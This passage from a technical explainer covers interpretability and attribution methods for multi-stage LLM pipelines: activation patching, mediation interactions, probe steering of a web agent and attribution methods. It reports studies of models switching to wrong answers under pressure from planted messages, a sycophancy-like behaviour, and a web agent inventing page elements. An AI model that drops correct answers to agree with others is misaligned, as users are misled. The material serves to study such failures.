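The patching experiment measured the probability of the correct letter, which does not depend on the classifier. With the messages in the user role, that probability was 0.764 lower on average than without them. The prompt with three messages is much longer than the prompt without them, so most of its tokens have no counterpart in the shorter one. Kumarappan and Mujoo did their internal analyses at the token just before the answer letter. They copied the residual stream vector at that token from the run without messages into the run with them.

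| Patched layer | Increase in the probability of the correct answer | Share of the 0.764 gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | About 0 | About 0% |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 | About 0.74 | 96.8% |

Recovery at the last layer had to be 100 percent because the patched vector alone determines the letter, so high recovery in the late layers is unsurprising. The useful finding is how early recovery becomes high. After a patch at layer 12, the later layers draw on the messages again and bring back the wrong answer, but by layer 18 the messages barely change the patched answer, even though they are still in the prompt. The last token therefore takes in most of their influence between these two layers. The experiment doesn't show how the model processed the messages themselves, because it did not patch any of their tokens.

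Kumarappan and Mujoo also patched attention and the feed-forward networks separately. At layer 17, restoring the attention output raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.547, while restoring the feed-forward output lowered it by 0.012. A large role for attention is unsurprising, because only attention can bring information from the messages to the last token. The experiment also showed that the feed-forward networks at that token added almost nothing.

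Mistral 7B showed the same pattern in the same layers. Its highest recovery, 99.5 percent, came from a patch at layer 30 of 32, close to the point where 100 percent is guaranteed.

Kumarappan and Mujoo studied the dissenting message by copying last-token activations between runs on 50 questions. With three wrong messages, the correct answer had a probability of 0.176. Patching in activations from the run with one dissenter raised it to an average of 0.599 across layers 14 to 18. They conclude that the dissenter keeps these layers in a nearly clean state. But in almost any run that is about to give the correct answer, the last-token activations should favour that answer, whatever the reason. Patching the tokens of the dissenting message would be a better test of how that message works.

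They also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features. Resetting the 100 features that the messages had changed most lowered the probability of the chosen wrong answer by 21.9 points but raised the probability of the correct answer by only 3.5 points. Most of the probability moved to the other two wrong answers, so these features explain little of the correct answer's drop in probability.

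Researchers had often blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models by rewarding answers people prefer, for making models too agreeable. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared chat models with versions that had only learned to predict text. Across four model families, the text-prediction versions had flip rates at least as high as the chat models' in 10 of 12 comparisons, so RLHF is unlikely to be the main cause.

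Fixed messages make the effect easy to attribute, since nothing else in the prompt changes. But the task is much simpler than stage three's. The model outputs one of four letters, and the messages contradict information it already has. Stage three usually receives a sensible suggestion and writes many lines of code, and it can drop the suggestion or return to it along the way.

### When the effect of one activation depends on the others

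The recovery score measures the effect of restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run. A researcher can also do the reverse and insert the corrupted activation into the clean run. Suppose that doing this in the caching example lowers the probability of "cache" from 0.80 to 0.65. This drop of 0.15 is much smaller than the 0.49 increase from restoring the clean activation in the corrupted run.

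Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain this gap using mediation analysis, which studies how a cause affects an outcome through variables in between. Such a variable is called a mediator, and the part of the effect that passes through it is an indirect effect. Here the cause is the idea, the mediator is the patched activation $M$, and the outcome $Y$ is the probability of "cache". Let $x$ be the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one. $Y(x', M(x))$ is then the outcome when the model reads the corrupted prompt but has the activation from the clean one. The two experiments measure

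$$\text{PIE} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x') = 0.59 - 0.10 = 0.49,$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')) = 0.80 - 0.65 = 0.15.$$

PIE stands for pure indirect effect and NIE for natural indirect effect. The interaction is the difference between them:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(x) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x') = -0.34.$$

This calculation, also used in the two-by-two experiment with ideas and filtering, measures how much the effect of one activation depends on what the rest of the model has received. The table compares the example with two other invented activations, all with a clean probability of 0.80 and a corrupted probability of 0.10.

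| Activation | Probability after restoring it | Probability after removing it | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can replace it | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.15 | −0.34 |
| Its effect simply adds to the others | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| It works only with others | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

A researcher would miss the activation in the last row by only restoring activations, and would underestimate the one in the first row by only removing them.

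Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer, because the residual stream always gives information a way around the patched component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a limit on their size:

$$|\text{INT}| \leq \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything that bypasses the component, and $\Psi$ is the computation from that point to the outcome. The last factor measures how sharply $\Psi$ curves, so there is no interaction if $\Psi$ is linear over the relevant range.

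The bound suggests that similar prompts should produce small interactions, and the experimental results are consistent with this. When the prompts differed only in whether a single word was singular or plural, ranking the attention heads of GPT-2 small by NIE gave almost the same order as ranking them by PIE, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task whose prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. For stage three, the two kinds of patching will therefore probably give more similar results if the researcher adds "on disk" to the caching idea than if they replace the idea with parallelising.

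That second task used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". The head with the largest PIE scored 2.575 in logit difference, but its NIE was only 0.294, so it would rank twelfth if heads were ranked by removing them one at a time. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring one alone did almost nothing, because other heads have to use what it detects.

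The effect of removing a group of heads depended on which other heads were still in place. Earlier research had identified 26 heads that perform this task. Removing them lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the 26 were in place, but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 were already gone. Scores for single components cannot reveal this dependence. A group of $n$ components has $2^n - n - 1$ possible interactions among two or more members, which is over 67 million for 26 heads.

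Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that interactions are useful evidence about what a component does, though their sign can be misleading. Four heads had negative interactions and seemed to be backups for the main heads that copy the name, but three of them had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were removed.

In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment with the dissenter, the correct answer had a probability of 0.842 with a dissenter and 0.176 without one, before any patching. Inserting activations from the run with a dissenter into the run without one raised the probability by 0.423, and doing the reverse lowered it by 0.247. These figures give an interaction of about −0.18 (0.247 − 0.423). Restoring the protective state recovers 64 percent of the difference between the runs, and removing it loses 37 percent, so the state is neither fully sufficient nor fully necessary, although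 Kumarappan and Mujoo describe it as both.

Abdelsalam and colleagues found similar patterns in both directions. One would expect this from the bound, since their prompts differed by only one or two small changes.

### A web agent that invents page elements

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried these methods in a less controlled setting. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a description of the page, a list of available actions and up to three of the agent's previous steps, so its earlier outputs became part of its later prompts, as they would at a hand-off between stages. The agent was supposed to choose from the list, but 32.6 percent of its 2,071 actions referred to something that was not there. It often tried to use a search box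 on a page without one.

A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. The researchers then used probes to steer the model, by adding a multiple of

$$\hat v = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

to the residual stream. Here $w$ and $\sigma$ are the probe's weights and standard deviations, and the division is coordinate by coordinate. The minus sign directs the push towards valid actions. They also tried strengthening attention heads and weakening feed-forward layers that seemed to be involved.

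| Intervention | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the end of the prompt, layer 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering at the start of the selector, layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same, with the action list in a different format | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Best adjustment of heads and feed-forward layers | 8.9% | 2.4% |

The selector is the part of the answer that identifies an element on the page. The model reaches it after writing a sentence of reasoning and beginning the action. The probe could predict errors before the model wrote anything, but steering was much less effective then. The study's two best-known results, the AUROC of 0.80 and the 85 percent of errors fixed, come from different points in the process.

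At the error rate in the full dataset, the best steering setting would reduce invalid actions from 32.6 to about 9.5 percent. The real benefit may be smaller. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have had only 41 errors, of which steering fixed 35, so a rough 95 percent interval for the share fixed runs from 72 to 93 percent. This setting was also the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. An action only has to be on the list to count as fixed, so it may still be the wrong thing to click.

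Steering was sensitive to the prompt's format. When the researchers replaced the structured action list with a numbered one, the same steering fixed 58.1 percent of errors. The probe had learned something about how the actions were written, as well as whether the model would invent one. Developers who often change a pipeline's prompts would need to test the steering again after each change, and perhaps train a new probe.

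The poor results from adjusting heads and feed-forward layers suggest that the behaviour is not controlled by any small group of the tested components. But adjusting components is a blunt test. Making one feed-forward layer's output ten times larger produced invalid actions that were often meaningless strings, unlike the agent's plausible mistakes.

Aghzal and colleagues also used patching to find which part of the prompt mattered when the model wrote "Search" for an element that did not exist. They added noise to one part at a time. The probability of "Search" was 0.325 with noise in the action list and 0.672 with noise in the task description. With noise in the action list, restoring the residual stream at the last layer raised the probability by up to 0.360. Recovery at the last layer is weak evidence of where the information came from, for the reason given earlier. The comparison between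 parts of the prompt is more useful, but it doesn't identify what in the action list led the model to search.

For valid actions, the source of information can differ from step to step. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before, so it could copy the element from its own history, and noise in the action list did not change its choice. In the other half, the list was the only source, and the noise changed the agent's choice. This is the redundancy problem from the ablation experiments, and examining the model's activations does not remove it. If an agent in stage three sees its own earlier attempts, "cache" may appear in those attempts as well as in the idea from stage two.

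The researchers also tried to build matched pairs of valid and invalid actions for patching. After the agent chose a valid action, they removed that action from the list and reran the step, hoping the agent would invent one. It did so in only 38 percent of cases, which may not be typical, since they could come from pages with few good alternatives. The original and altered runs then diverged quickly. At the next step, they chose the same element 28.1 percent of the time, and their pages shared only about half of their combined vocabulary.

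A researcher can avoid this problem for stage three's first call by writing both prompts by hand. But if stage three then runs its code, reads the error messages and tries again, its second prompt will depend on what it wrote in the first call. A caching program and a parallel one will usually fail in different ways, so the second prompts will no longer line up token by token.

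## Attributing long outputs to passages written by earlier stages

Stage three's program is hundreds of tokens long, but most attribution methods, like the patching experiments above, explain one token at a time. To find out how much of the program came from "cache the parsed records", a researcher has to combine many of these explanations or choose a part of the output to represent the rest.

### Why adding up token scores favours boilerplate

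The simplest way to combine the scores is to add them. As *ContextCite* (2024) sets out, the probability of a whole response $R$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $r_1, r_2, \ldots$, so with a prompt $x$ the logarithms add up:

$$\log p(R \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}).$$

In an invented example, stage three writes a 400-token program from a prompt containing the script, the idea, and a standing instruction to use type hints and docstrings. The researcher keeps the program's text fixed, removes one passage from the prompt, and records how much the log probability of each token in the program falls.

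| Tokens in the program | Drop without the script | Drop without the idea | Drop without the formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1 token that commits to caching | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 60 names copied from the script | 180.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 339 other tokens | 17.0 | 3.4 | 33.9 |
| Total | 197.4 | 5.5 | 33.9 |

The idea receives about 2 percent of the total credit. The formatting instruction receives 14 percent, although docstrings don't affect the running time. The totals show which passages made this exact text likely, but most of the text is variable names and syntax that a program without a cache would also contain.

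Keeping the text fixed also hides some of the idea's influence. The lines after the first mention of a cache follow from the code above them, so attribution assigns little of their content to the idea, as with patching late in a program.

### Choosing a better target

At the token that commits to caching, the idea receives 84 percent of the credit. To find that token, the researcher can run the model on the finished program twice, once with each of two competing ideas in the prompt, and compare the log probabilities:

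$$d_i = \log p(r_i \mid x_{\text{cache}}, r_{<i}) - \log p(r_i \mid x_{\text{parallel}}, r_{<i}).$$

One forward pass gives the probability of every token in a fixed text, so two passes are enough. The first large value of $d_i$ marks the commitment. The commitment may come earlier than expected, such as in a comment at the top of the file. If the model commits gradually, through an import and then a function name, the target can be that whole stretch of code.

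Another option is to compare two complete programs, one that caches and one that uses several cores, and use the difference between their log probabilities as the target. This cancels much of the effect of the boilerplate they share. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasting long responses, such as verse and prose, to find the attention heads behind a behaviour that no single token expresses.

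### Removing passages and fitting a linear model

*ContextCite* is the origin of a widely used method that works in four steps.

1. Split the prompt into $n$ passages, such as sentences or functions.
2. Draw $K$ random masks. In mask $v_k$, the entry $v_{kj}$ is 1 if passage $j$ stays and 0 if it goes.
3. For each mask, run the model on what remains of the prompt and record $f(v_k)$, for example the log probability of the target.
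4. Fit a linear model that predicts $f$ from the mask, with a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f(v_k) - b - \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j v_{kj}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{n} |w_j|.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the score of passage $j$. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so $K$ can be smaller than $n$ if only a few passages matter. The method requires $K$ forward passes and no backward passes. Leave-one-out, which removes each passage once, requires $n+1$ forward passes. Each pass gives the probability of every output token, so the same passes can score the whole program and any single token in it.

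This method requires token probabilities but no activations, so it is close to black-box ablation, except that stage three doesn't write a new program. This removes sampling noise, but the score then measures how well the original text fits the altered prompt. Without the idea, stage three might still write a cache but call it "store" instead of "records". The probability of the original text would then fall even though the approach hadn't changed.

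Fitting over many masks handles repeated information better than leave-one-out does. In the earlier example, where either stage two's sentence or an old comment raised the success rate from 40 to 60 percent, leave-one-out misses both sources. An unpenalised fit to the success rates of all four combinations gives each source

$$\frac{60+60}{2} - \frac{60+40}{2} = 10 \text{ points},$$

which equals its Shapley value. With few masks or a strong penalty, the fit may still drop one of the two.

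### Gradient methods

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient of the target $m$ with respect to every input and activation at once. The simplest score, called saliency, is the size of the gradient at each input. It can miss important inputs, because the gradient is close to zero wherever the model's response has levelled off. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, recommends integrated gradients as a remedy. This method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

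$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $m(x) - m(x')$. According to the notes, computing them takes roughly 50 to 300 passes through the model. The scores depend on the baseline, and for stage three the competing idea is a more natural baseline than a row of zeros.

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the result of exact patching. If $a$ is an activation, the estimated effect of copying it from the clean run into the corrupted run is

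$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a m,$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every layer and token, whereas the map described in the previous section required 16,000 patched runs.

The estimate assumes that $m$ changes linearly with the activation, so its accuracy depends on the choice of $m$. In the earlier example, patching raised the probability of "cache" from 0.10 to 0.59, a rise of 2.56 in logit difference. If the activation has a linear effect on the logit difference, attribution patching estimates this rise exactly. If $m$ is the probability instead, the gradient in the corrupted run includes the factor $p(1-p) = 0.09$, and the estimate is $0.09 \times 2.56 = 0.23$, less than half of the true increase of 0.49.

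Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared exact and approximate patching on long responses. They ranked the attention heads of three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters, then altered the top-ranked heads to make the models refuse requests, flatter users less or write in verse. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the highest score for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table shows the average over all the steering methods, strengths and numbers of heads they tried.

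| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Exact activation patching | 40% |
| Attribution patching | 40% |
| Probes | 34% |
| Random choice | 27% |
| Switching off attention | 26% |

The approximation lost nothing on average. The comparison is weaker evidence of where influence normally travels, because under some settings, altering a random 3 percent of the heads reduced flattery in every test response, and on some models and tasks, altering all the heads at once worked as well as altering a careful selection.

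A single backward pass can compute the gradient of a long output's summed log probability, but this has the boilerplate problem. Scoring $M$ output tokens separately takes $M$ backward passes. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours to explain one 5,000-token output.

Some recent gradient methods change what is explained or the unit of text that is scored. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores inputs by their effect on one token's logit, on the model's full distribution over next tokens, or on the model's uncertainty. On deletion tests, the distribution and uncertainty targets did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* adds up integrated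 gradients within segments of a model's written reasoning, and finds that only a small fraction of the text contributes meaningfully to the answer.

### Scores based on attention

Attention weights are available after one forward pass, but each layer has its own. Attention rollout combines them by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers:

$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} \tilde{A}^{(\ell-1)}.$$

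Here each $A^{(\ell)}$ accounts for the residual stream. If the last token takes 20 percent of its information from a token in the script, and that token took 50 percent of its information from the idea, this path gives the idea a score of 0.1. The multiplication ignores the feed-forward networks and the content that attention moves, so a large weight on a vector that carries little information counts as much as the same weight on an informative one. Bau Lab's notes also cite experiments in which very different attention patterns led to the same prediction.

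FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues introduce, accounts for the content. An attention head moves $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ from source token $j$ to output token $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is a vector that depends only on the source. The contribution of $j$ to a whole span $S$ of output tokens is therefore

$$Z_j = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}.$$

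The software computes each $v_j$ once, however long the output is. It then scores the contribution by how much the span's combined vector $Y$ would shrink without it:

$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert Y \rVert_1 - \lVert Y - Z_j \rVert_1\big).$$

With an output of 5,000 tokens, this took less than 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest of the other methods.

FlashTrace also deals with text that the model writes before its answer. If stage three reasons about the script before it writes any code, the code will draw mostly on that reasoning. In a pilot test by Pan and colleagues, which used only one example, the reasoning received about 80 percent of the credit when it was short and over 90 percent when it was long.

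FlashTrace therefore traces the reasoning back to the prompt in a further step. Suppose the code draws 2 percent on the idea, 8 percent on the script and 90 percent on the reasoning. If the most relevant parts of the reasoning draw 30 percent on the idea and 40 percent on the script, the final scores are

$$0.02 + 0.90 \times 0.30 = 0.29 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.08 + 0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.44.$$

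The remaining 0.27 stays within the reasoning unless the software takes more steps. This happens within a single call, where one model computed every activation. Multiplying scores across separate calls requires stronger assumptions.

Pan and colleagues' ablation doesn't support their claim that this second step brings a significant improvement. On questions that require several facts, a deletion test, where lower is better, gave 0.127 without the step and 0.128 with it. A related score improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. Most of FlashTrace's advantage on this task must come from treating the output as one span.

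The paper also notes that formatting and connective tokens can receive more credit than their meaning warrants because they feed into the same residual stream, which matters for code. Boilerplate therefore remains a problem even when a whole span can be explained efficiently, and it is still worth choosing a good span. Pan and colleagues did find that using only the final token of the answer cut the share of key evidence found from 38.4 to 16.1 percent, but they chose that token for its position, and the last token of a program rarely decides the program's approach.

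### Graphs of learned features

The methods so far connect passages to outputs without describing the computation in between. Attribution graphs, in the form Ameisen and colleagues developed in 2025, are meant to describe that computation. A researcher first trains a separate network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as "repeated work" or "storing results".

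The researcher then runs the model on one prompt and holds the attention weights and normalisation at their recorded values. Under these conditions, each feature's input is a linear function of earlier features. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of all direct linear paths between them. Extra nodes represent whatever the imitation fails to reproduce. After removing weak edges, the researcher might see a path from the words "cache" and "parsed", through a feature for storing results, to the first token of the caching code.

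Building a graph takes a forward pass and about one backward pass for each node whose inputs it shows, in addition to the compute needed to train the features. A graph usually explains one output token, so a long program would need several graphs or a well-chosen target. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also leaves out why the model attended to the idea, which is a central question at a hand-off. Pan and colleagues suggest finding the passages that matter with a method that takes less compute, then examining the features there.

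*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) also uses the term "attribution graph", but for something simpler. The nodes are pieces of text, and the edges record how much each generated piece depends on the prompt and on earlier pieces. Adding up the paths back to the prompt improved scores on faithfulness tests by up to 40 percent on average. For stage three, such a graph could show that the idea influenced the loop at the end of the program only through the line that created the cache.

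The table compares the costs for a single target, such as one token or one summed log probability.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ for $n$ passages | 0 |
| Linear model on random masks | $K$ for $K$ masks | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | One per step along the path | One per step |
| Attention rollout | 1 | 0 |
| FlashTrace | 1, plus about the same computation for each tracing step | 0 |
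| Graph of learned features | 1, after training the features | About one per node |

### Finding the cause of an agent's action

If stage three is an agent that retries its code after errors, its prompt grows into a long history, and scoring every sentence is expensive. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, narrow the search in two steps. They first reveal the history one item at a time and measure how much each item $C_i$ raises the log probability of the agent's final action $a$:

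$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1}).$$

They then examine the sentences in the items with the largest gains. Each sentence $s$ gets the sum of two scores. "Drop" is the loss in log probability when $s$ is missing from the history $C$ up to that item, and "Hold" compares $s$ alone with that history. The term for the full history cancels, leaving

$$\text{Drop} + \text{Hold} = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s).$$

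The result compares a sentence on its own with everything except that sentence. This helps when two sentences contain the same information, because Drop may be zero for both, but Hold can still rank them above irrelevant ones.

The first step lacks this protection because its scores depend on the order of the history. Suppose either the script's old comment or stage two's idea is enough to raise the probability of caching from 0.40 to 0.60, and adding the other has no further effect. Whichever comes first then scores $\ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41$, and the other scores 0.

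Qian and colleagues tested the method on nine agent runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, eight of which they designed themselves. In the ninth, the agent had to identify a country from a library catalogue and wrongly answered "Belarus". The method traced the answer to an early search result that mentioned a book on Belarusian history, which the agent had never connected to the question.

As a numerical check, five people marked the sentences most likely to have caused each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. The method's top-ranked sentence was among them 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages match 17 and 15 correct out of 18, so the difference is probably two cases. The labels are also a weak standard because they record what people expect an agent to rely on, and attribution is most useful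 when an agent has relied on something else.

### Checking scores by deleting passages

A deletion test needs no human labels. The experimenter removes the highest-scoring passages first and measures how quickly the target's probability falls. A common summary, called RISE, averages this probability over all the deletion steps, so a lower value means a better ranking. Pan and colleagues masked 5 percent of the prompt at each step, for 20 steps, and measured the probability of the model's reasoning and answer together.

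On 133 Python exercises, FlashTrace scored 0.013, while two versions of an older method scored about 0.71. The gap on the other tasks was at most 0.05. An average of 0.71 means the target stayed likely even after most of the prompt was removed, which is hard to believe for a complete program. It would make more sense if the older method's target was only the last line, which is largely determined by the code above it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for using FlashTrace on stage three.

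Deletion tests can also mislead when sources repeat each other. Suppose the sources are the same idea and comment, plus a note about file sizes whose removal lowers the probability of caching by 0.05. In the original run, stage three followed the idea and did not use the comment. The correct ranking is the idea first, then the note, then the comment.

| Order of deletion | After one | After two | After three | Average |
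|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea, comment, note | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.450 |
| Note, idea, comment | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.483 |
| Idea, note, comment (correct) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.500 |

The correct ranking gets the worst score of the three. Swapping the idea and the comment would change none of the averages, so the test cannot show which one stage three used. This situation is common in pipelines. For example, if stage three received both the full list of ideas and stage two's choice, its prompt would contain "cache the parsed records" twice.

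The opposite problem arises when every source is necessary. In one of Pan and colleagues' tasks, a model must follow a chain of assignments, such as $X_1 = 7$ and $X_2 = X_1$, scattered through irrelevant text. FlashTrace ranked 51 to 76 percent of the relevant tokens in its top tenth, compared with 14 to 25 percent for the older method. Yet their RISE scores were similar, at 0.110 to 0.143 for FlashTrace and 0.102 to 0.161 for the older method. This is probably because deleting one link breaks the chain, so a method can do well on the test after finding only part of the evidence.

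To handle repeated sources, the experimenter groups passages that give the same advice and deletes each group as a unit, as in ablation. In the example, removing the idea and the comment together lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.40, so the group ranks above the note. Grouping doesn't show how much each passage in the group contributed, and swapping in a competing idea shows only which source stage three follows when the two disagree.

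## Joining findings from separate stages into one account

The simplest way to join attribution scores from two stages is to multiply them. Suppose stage one's prompt contains a note that a search tool retrieved from an earlier project. Attribution in stage three gives the idea "cache the parsed records" 0.6 of the credit for a block of code, and attribution in stage one gives the note 0.5 of the credit for that idea. The note's share of the credit for the code is then $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$.

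### What the product assumes

FlashTrace multiplies shares in a similar way, but within a single call. Across calls, the two scores may measure influence on different things. Stage one's score may measure influence on the log probability of the exact sentence, while stage three's measures influence on the decision to cache. If the note supplied only the word "parsed", it could receive half the credit for the sentence without influencing that decision.

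Measuring changes in probability at both stages removes this mismatch. Suppose stage three always writes a cache when it receives the caching idea, and does so in 40 percent of runs when it receives most other ideas, a difference of 0.6. Whether the product of the two changes is right then depends on the filter between the stages. The table gives four invented cases.

| Behaviour of the filter | Chance that stage one lists caching, without → with the note | Chance that stage two chooses it, without → with the note | Product | True effect on the code |
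|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses caching whenever the list contains it | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chooses caching in a fifth of the runs that list it | 0.5 → 1 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Falls back on "parse each file once and reuse the result" | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Turns against the several-cores idea because of what the note added to it | 1 → 1 | 0.2 → 0.9 | 0 | 0.42 |

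A researcher who starts from a run in which stage two chose caching can easily overlook the case where it rarely does so, because that run is already one of the exceptions. In the fallback case, the alternative idea also leads to a cache, so the note changes the sentence but not the program. In the last case, the note doesn't affect the caching idea and affects the code only through a rejected idea.

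The correct calculation covers everything stage two might pass on. Let $n$ be 1 with the note and 0 without it, and let $c$ be the choice. Because the chosen text screens off earlier stages, the note's effect is

$$\sum_c \big[p(c \mid t, n{=}1) - p(c \mid t, n{=}0)\big]\; P(\text{cache} \mid t, c).$$

This reduces to a product if the first score measures the change in what stage two *chooses*, and all the other choices lead to a cache equally often.

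Effects measured at separate stages may also not sum to the total effect. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reruns an agent from a chosen step many times and records how the outcomes shift. In one synthetic test, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose a fresh draw of either step goes wrong with probability 0.3, which matches the paper's total effect of 0.91. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the chance of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.09. Redrawing only the later step lowers it to 0.30. The effects of 0.91 and 0.70 sum to 1.61. Shah's estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

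### Three assumptions that agents break

In the 2026 position paper *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue that the interpretability methods rest on assumptions that agents violate. They draw on the web-agent experiments described earlier and name three: localizability, stationarity and a closed system.

A behaviour is localizable when a small set of tokens or components within one step produces it. In a factual task, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, so the researcher knows which words matter. In the web agent, decoding the later layers into words showed the model settling on generic labels such as "Search" and "Find", but neither the decoding nor the patching revealed which property of the action list caused the behaviour.

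A pipeline makes the relevant tokens easier to find, because the software puts the idea in a known place in the prompt, but it doesn't make the computation more local. Stage two's preference may depend on all eight ideas at once, and many attention heads may contribute to it.

Stationarity means that inputs stay comparable, so a clean and a corrupted run can differ in only one controlled respect. Agents violate this assumption because their context grows after every action, and a failure may appear several steps after the decision that caused it. Attempts to build matched pairs for the web agent worked in only 38 percent of cases. A fixed pipeline violates the assumption much less because its stages and prompt templates stay the same. A researcher can save the hand-off to stage three, change the idea in it and rerun that stage as often as necessary. A pipeline with a loop loses this advantage,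 because a failed test that sends the run back to stage one changes all the later prompts.

The closed-system assumption is that the model's computation determines the outcome. It can fail when a model uses a website, because the site may change between visits and identical computations can then lead to different results. In the running example, only the final test depends on the outside world, and a researcher can repeat it on the same machine with the same files. The example therefore violates the assumption less than an open-ended agent does, provided the researcher can restore the original conditions.

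Restoring a saved state does not always reproduce the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved and restored 24 states of a benchmark environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of the model. When the restored processes started from the same random seed as the original, five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

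The snapshots did not record how far the original run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every difference between the copies and the original run. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the fault, as would checking only the final grade, which never changed.

### Random differences after one changed token

Two runs can diverge after a researcher edits the prompt, even if both start from exactly the same restored state. When stage three writes one different token, the probabilities of all later tokens can change, and the software usually also makes new random draws. The two programs may then differ in structure, variable names and bugs for reasons unrelated to the idea.

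Averaging over many runs evens out these differences. This approach requires no assumption about how the software samples, but it shows only how often each outcome occurs. It can also require a large number of runs, since 100 per version left a standard error of 7 points in the earlier example.

Sharing random numbers between paired runs can lower the cost. If $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the results with and without the change, then

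$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_1 - Y_0) = \mathrm{Var}(Y_1) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_0) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0).$$

If the success rates are 60 and 46 percent, a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs would halve the variance of the estimated difference between the rates, and therefore halve the number of runs needed.

Setting the same seed may not achieve this. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) note in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that runs with different input lengths can use different parts of the random sequence. They save the random number generator's state for each output position and reuse it at the same position in the other run. This still doesn't keep the content aligned, because if one program has an extra line near the top, every later draw applies to a different part of the code. Shah leaves shared random numbers to future work because they are hard to apply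 once the contexts diverge.

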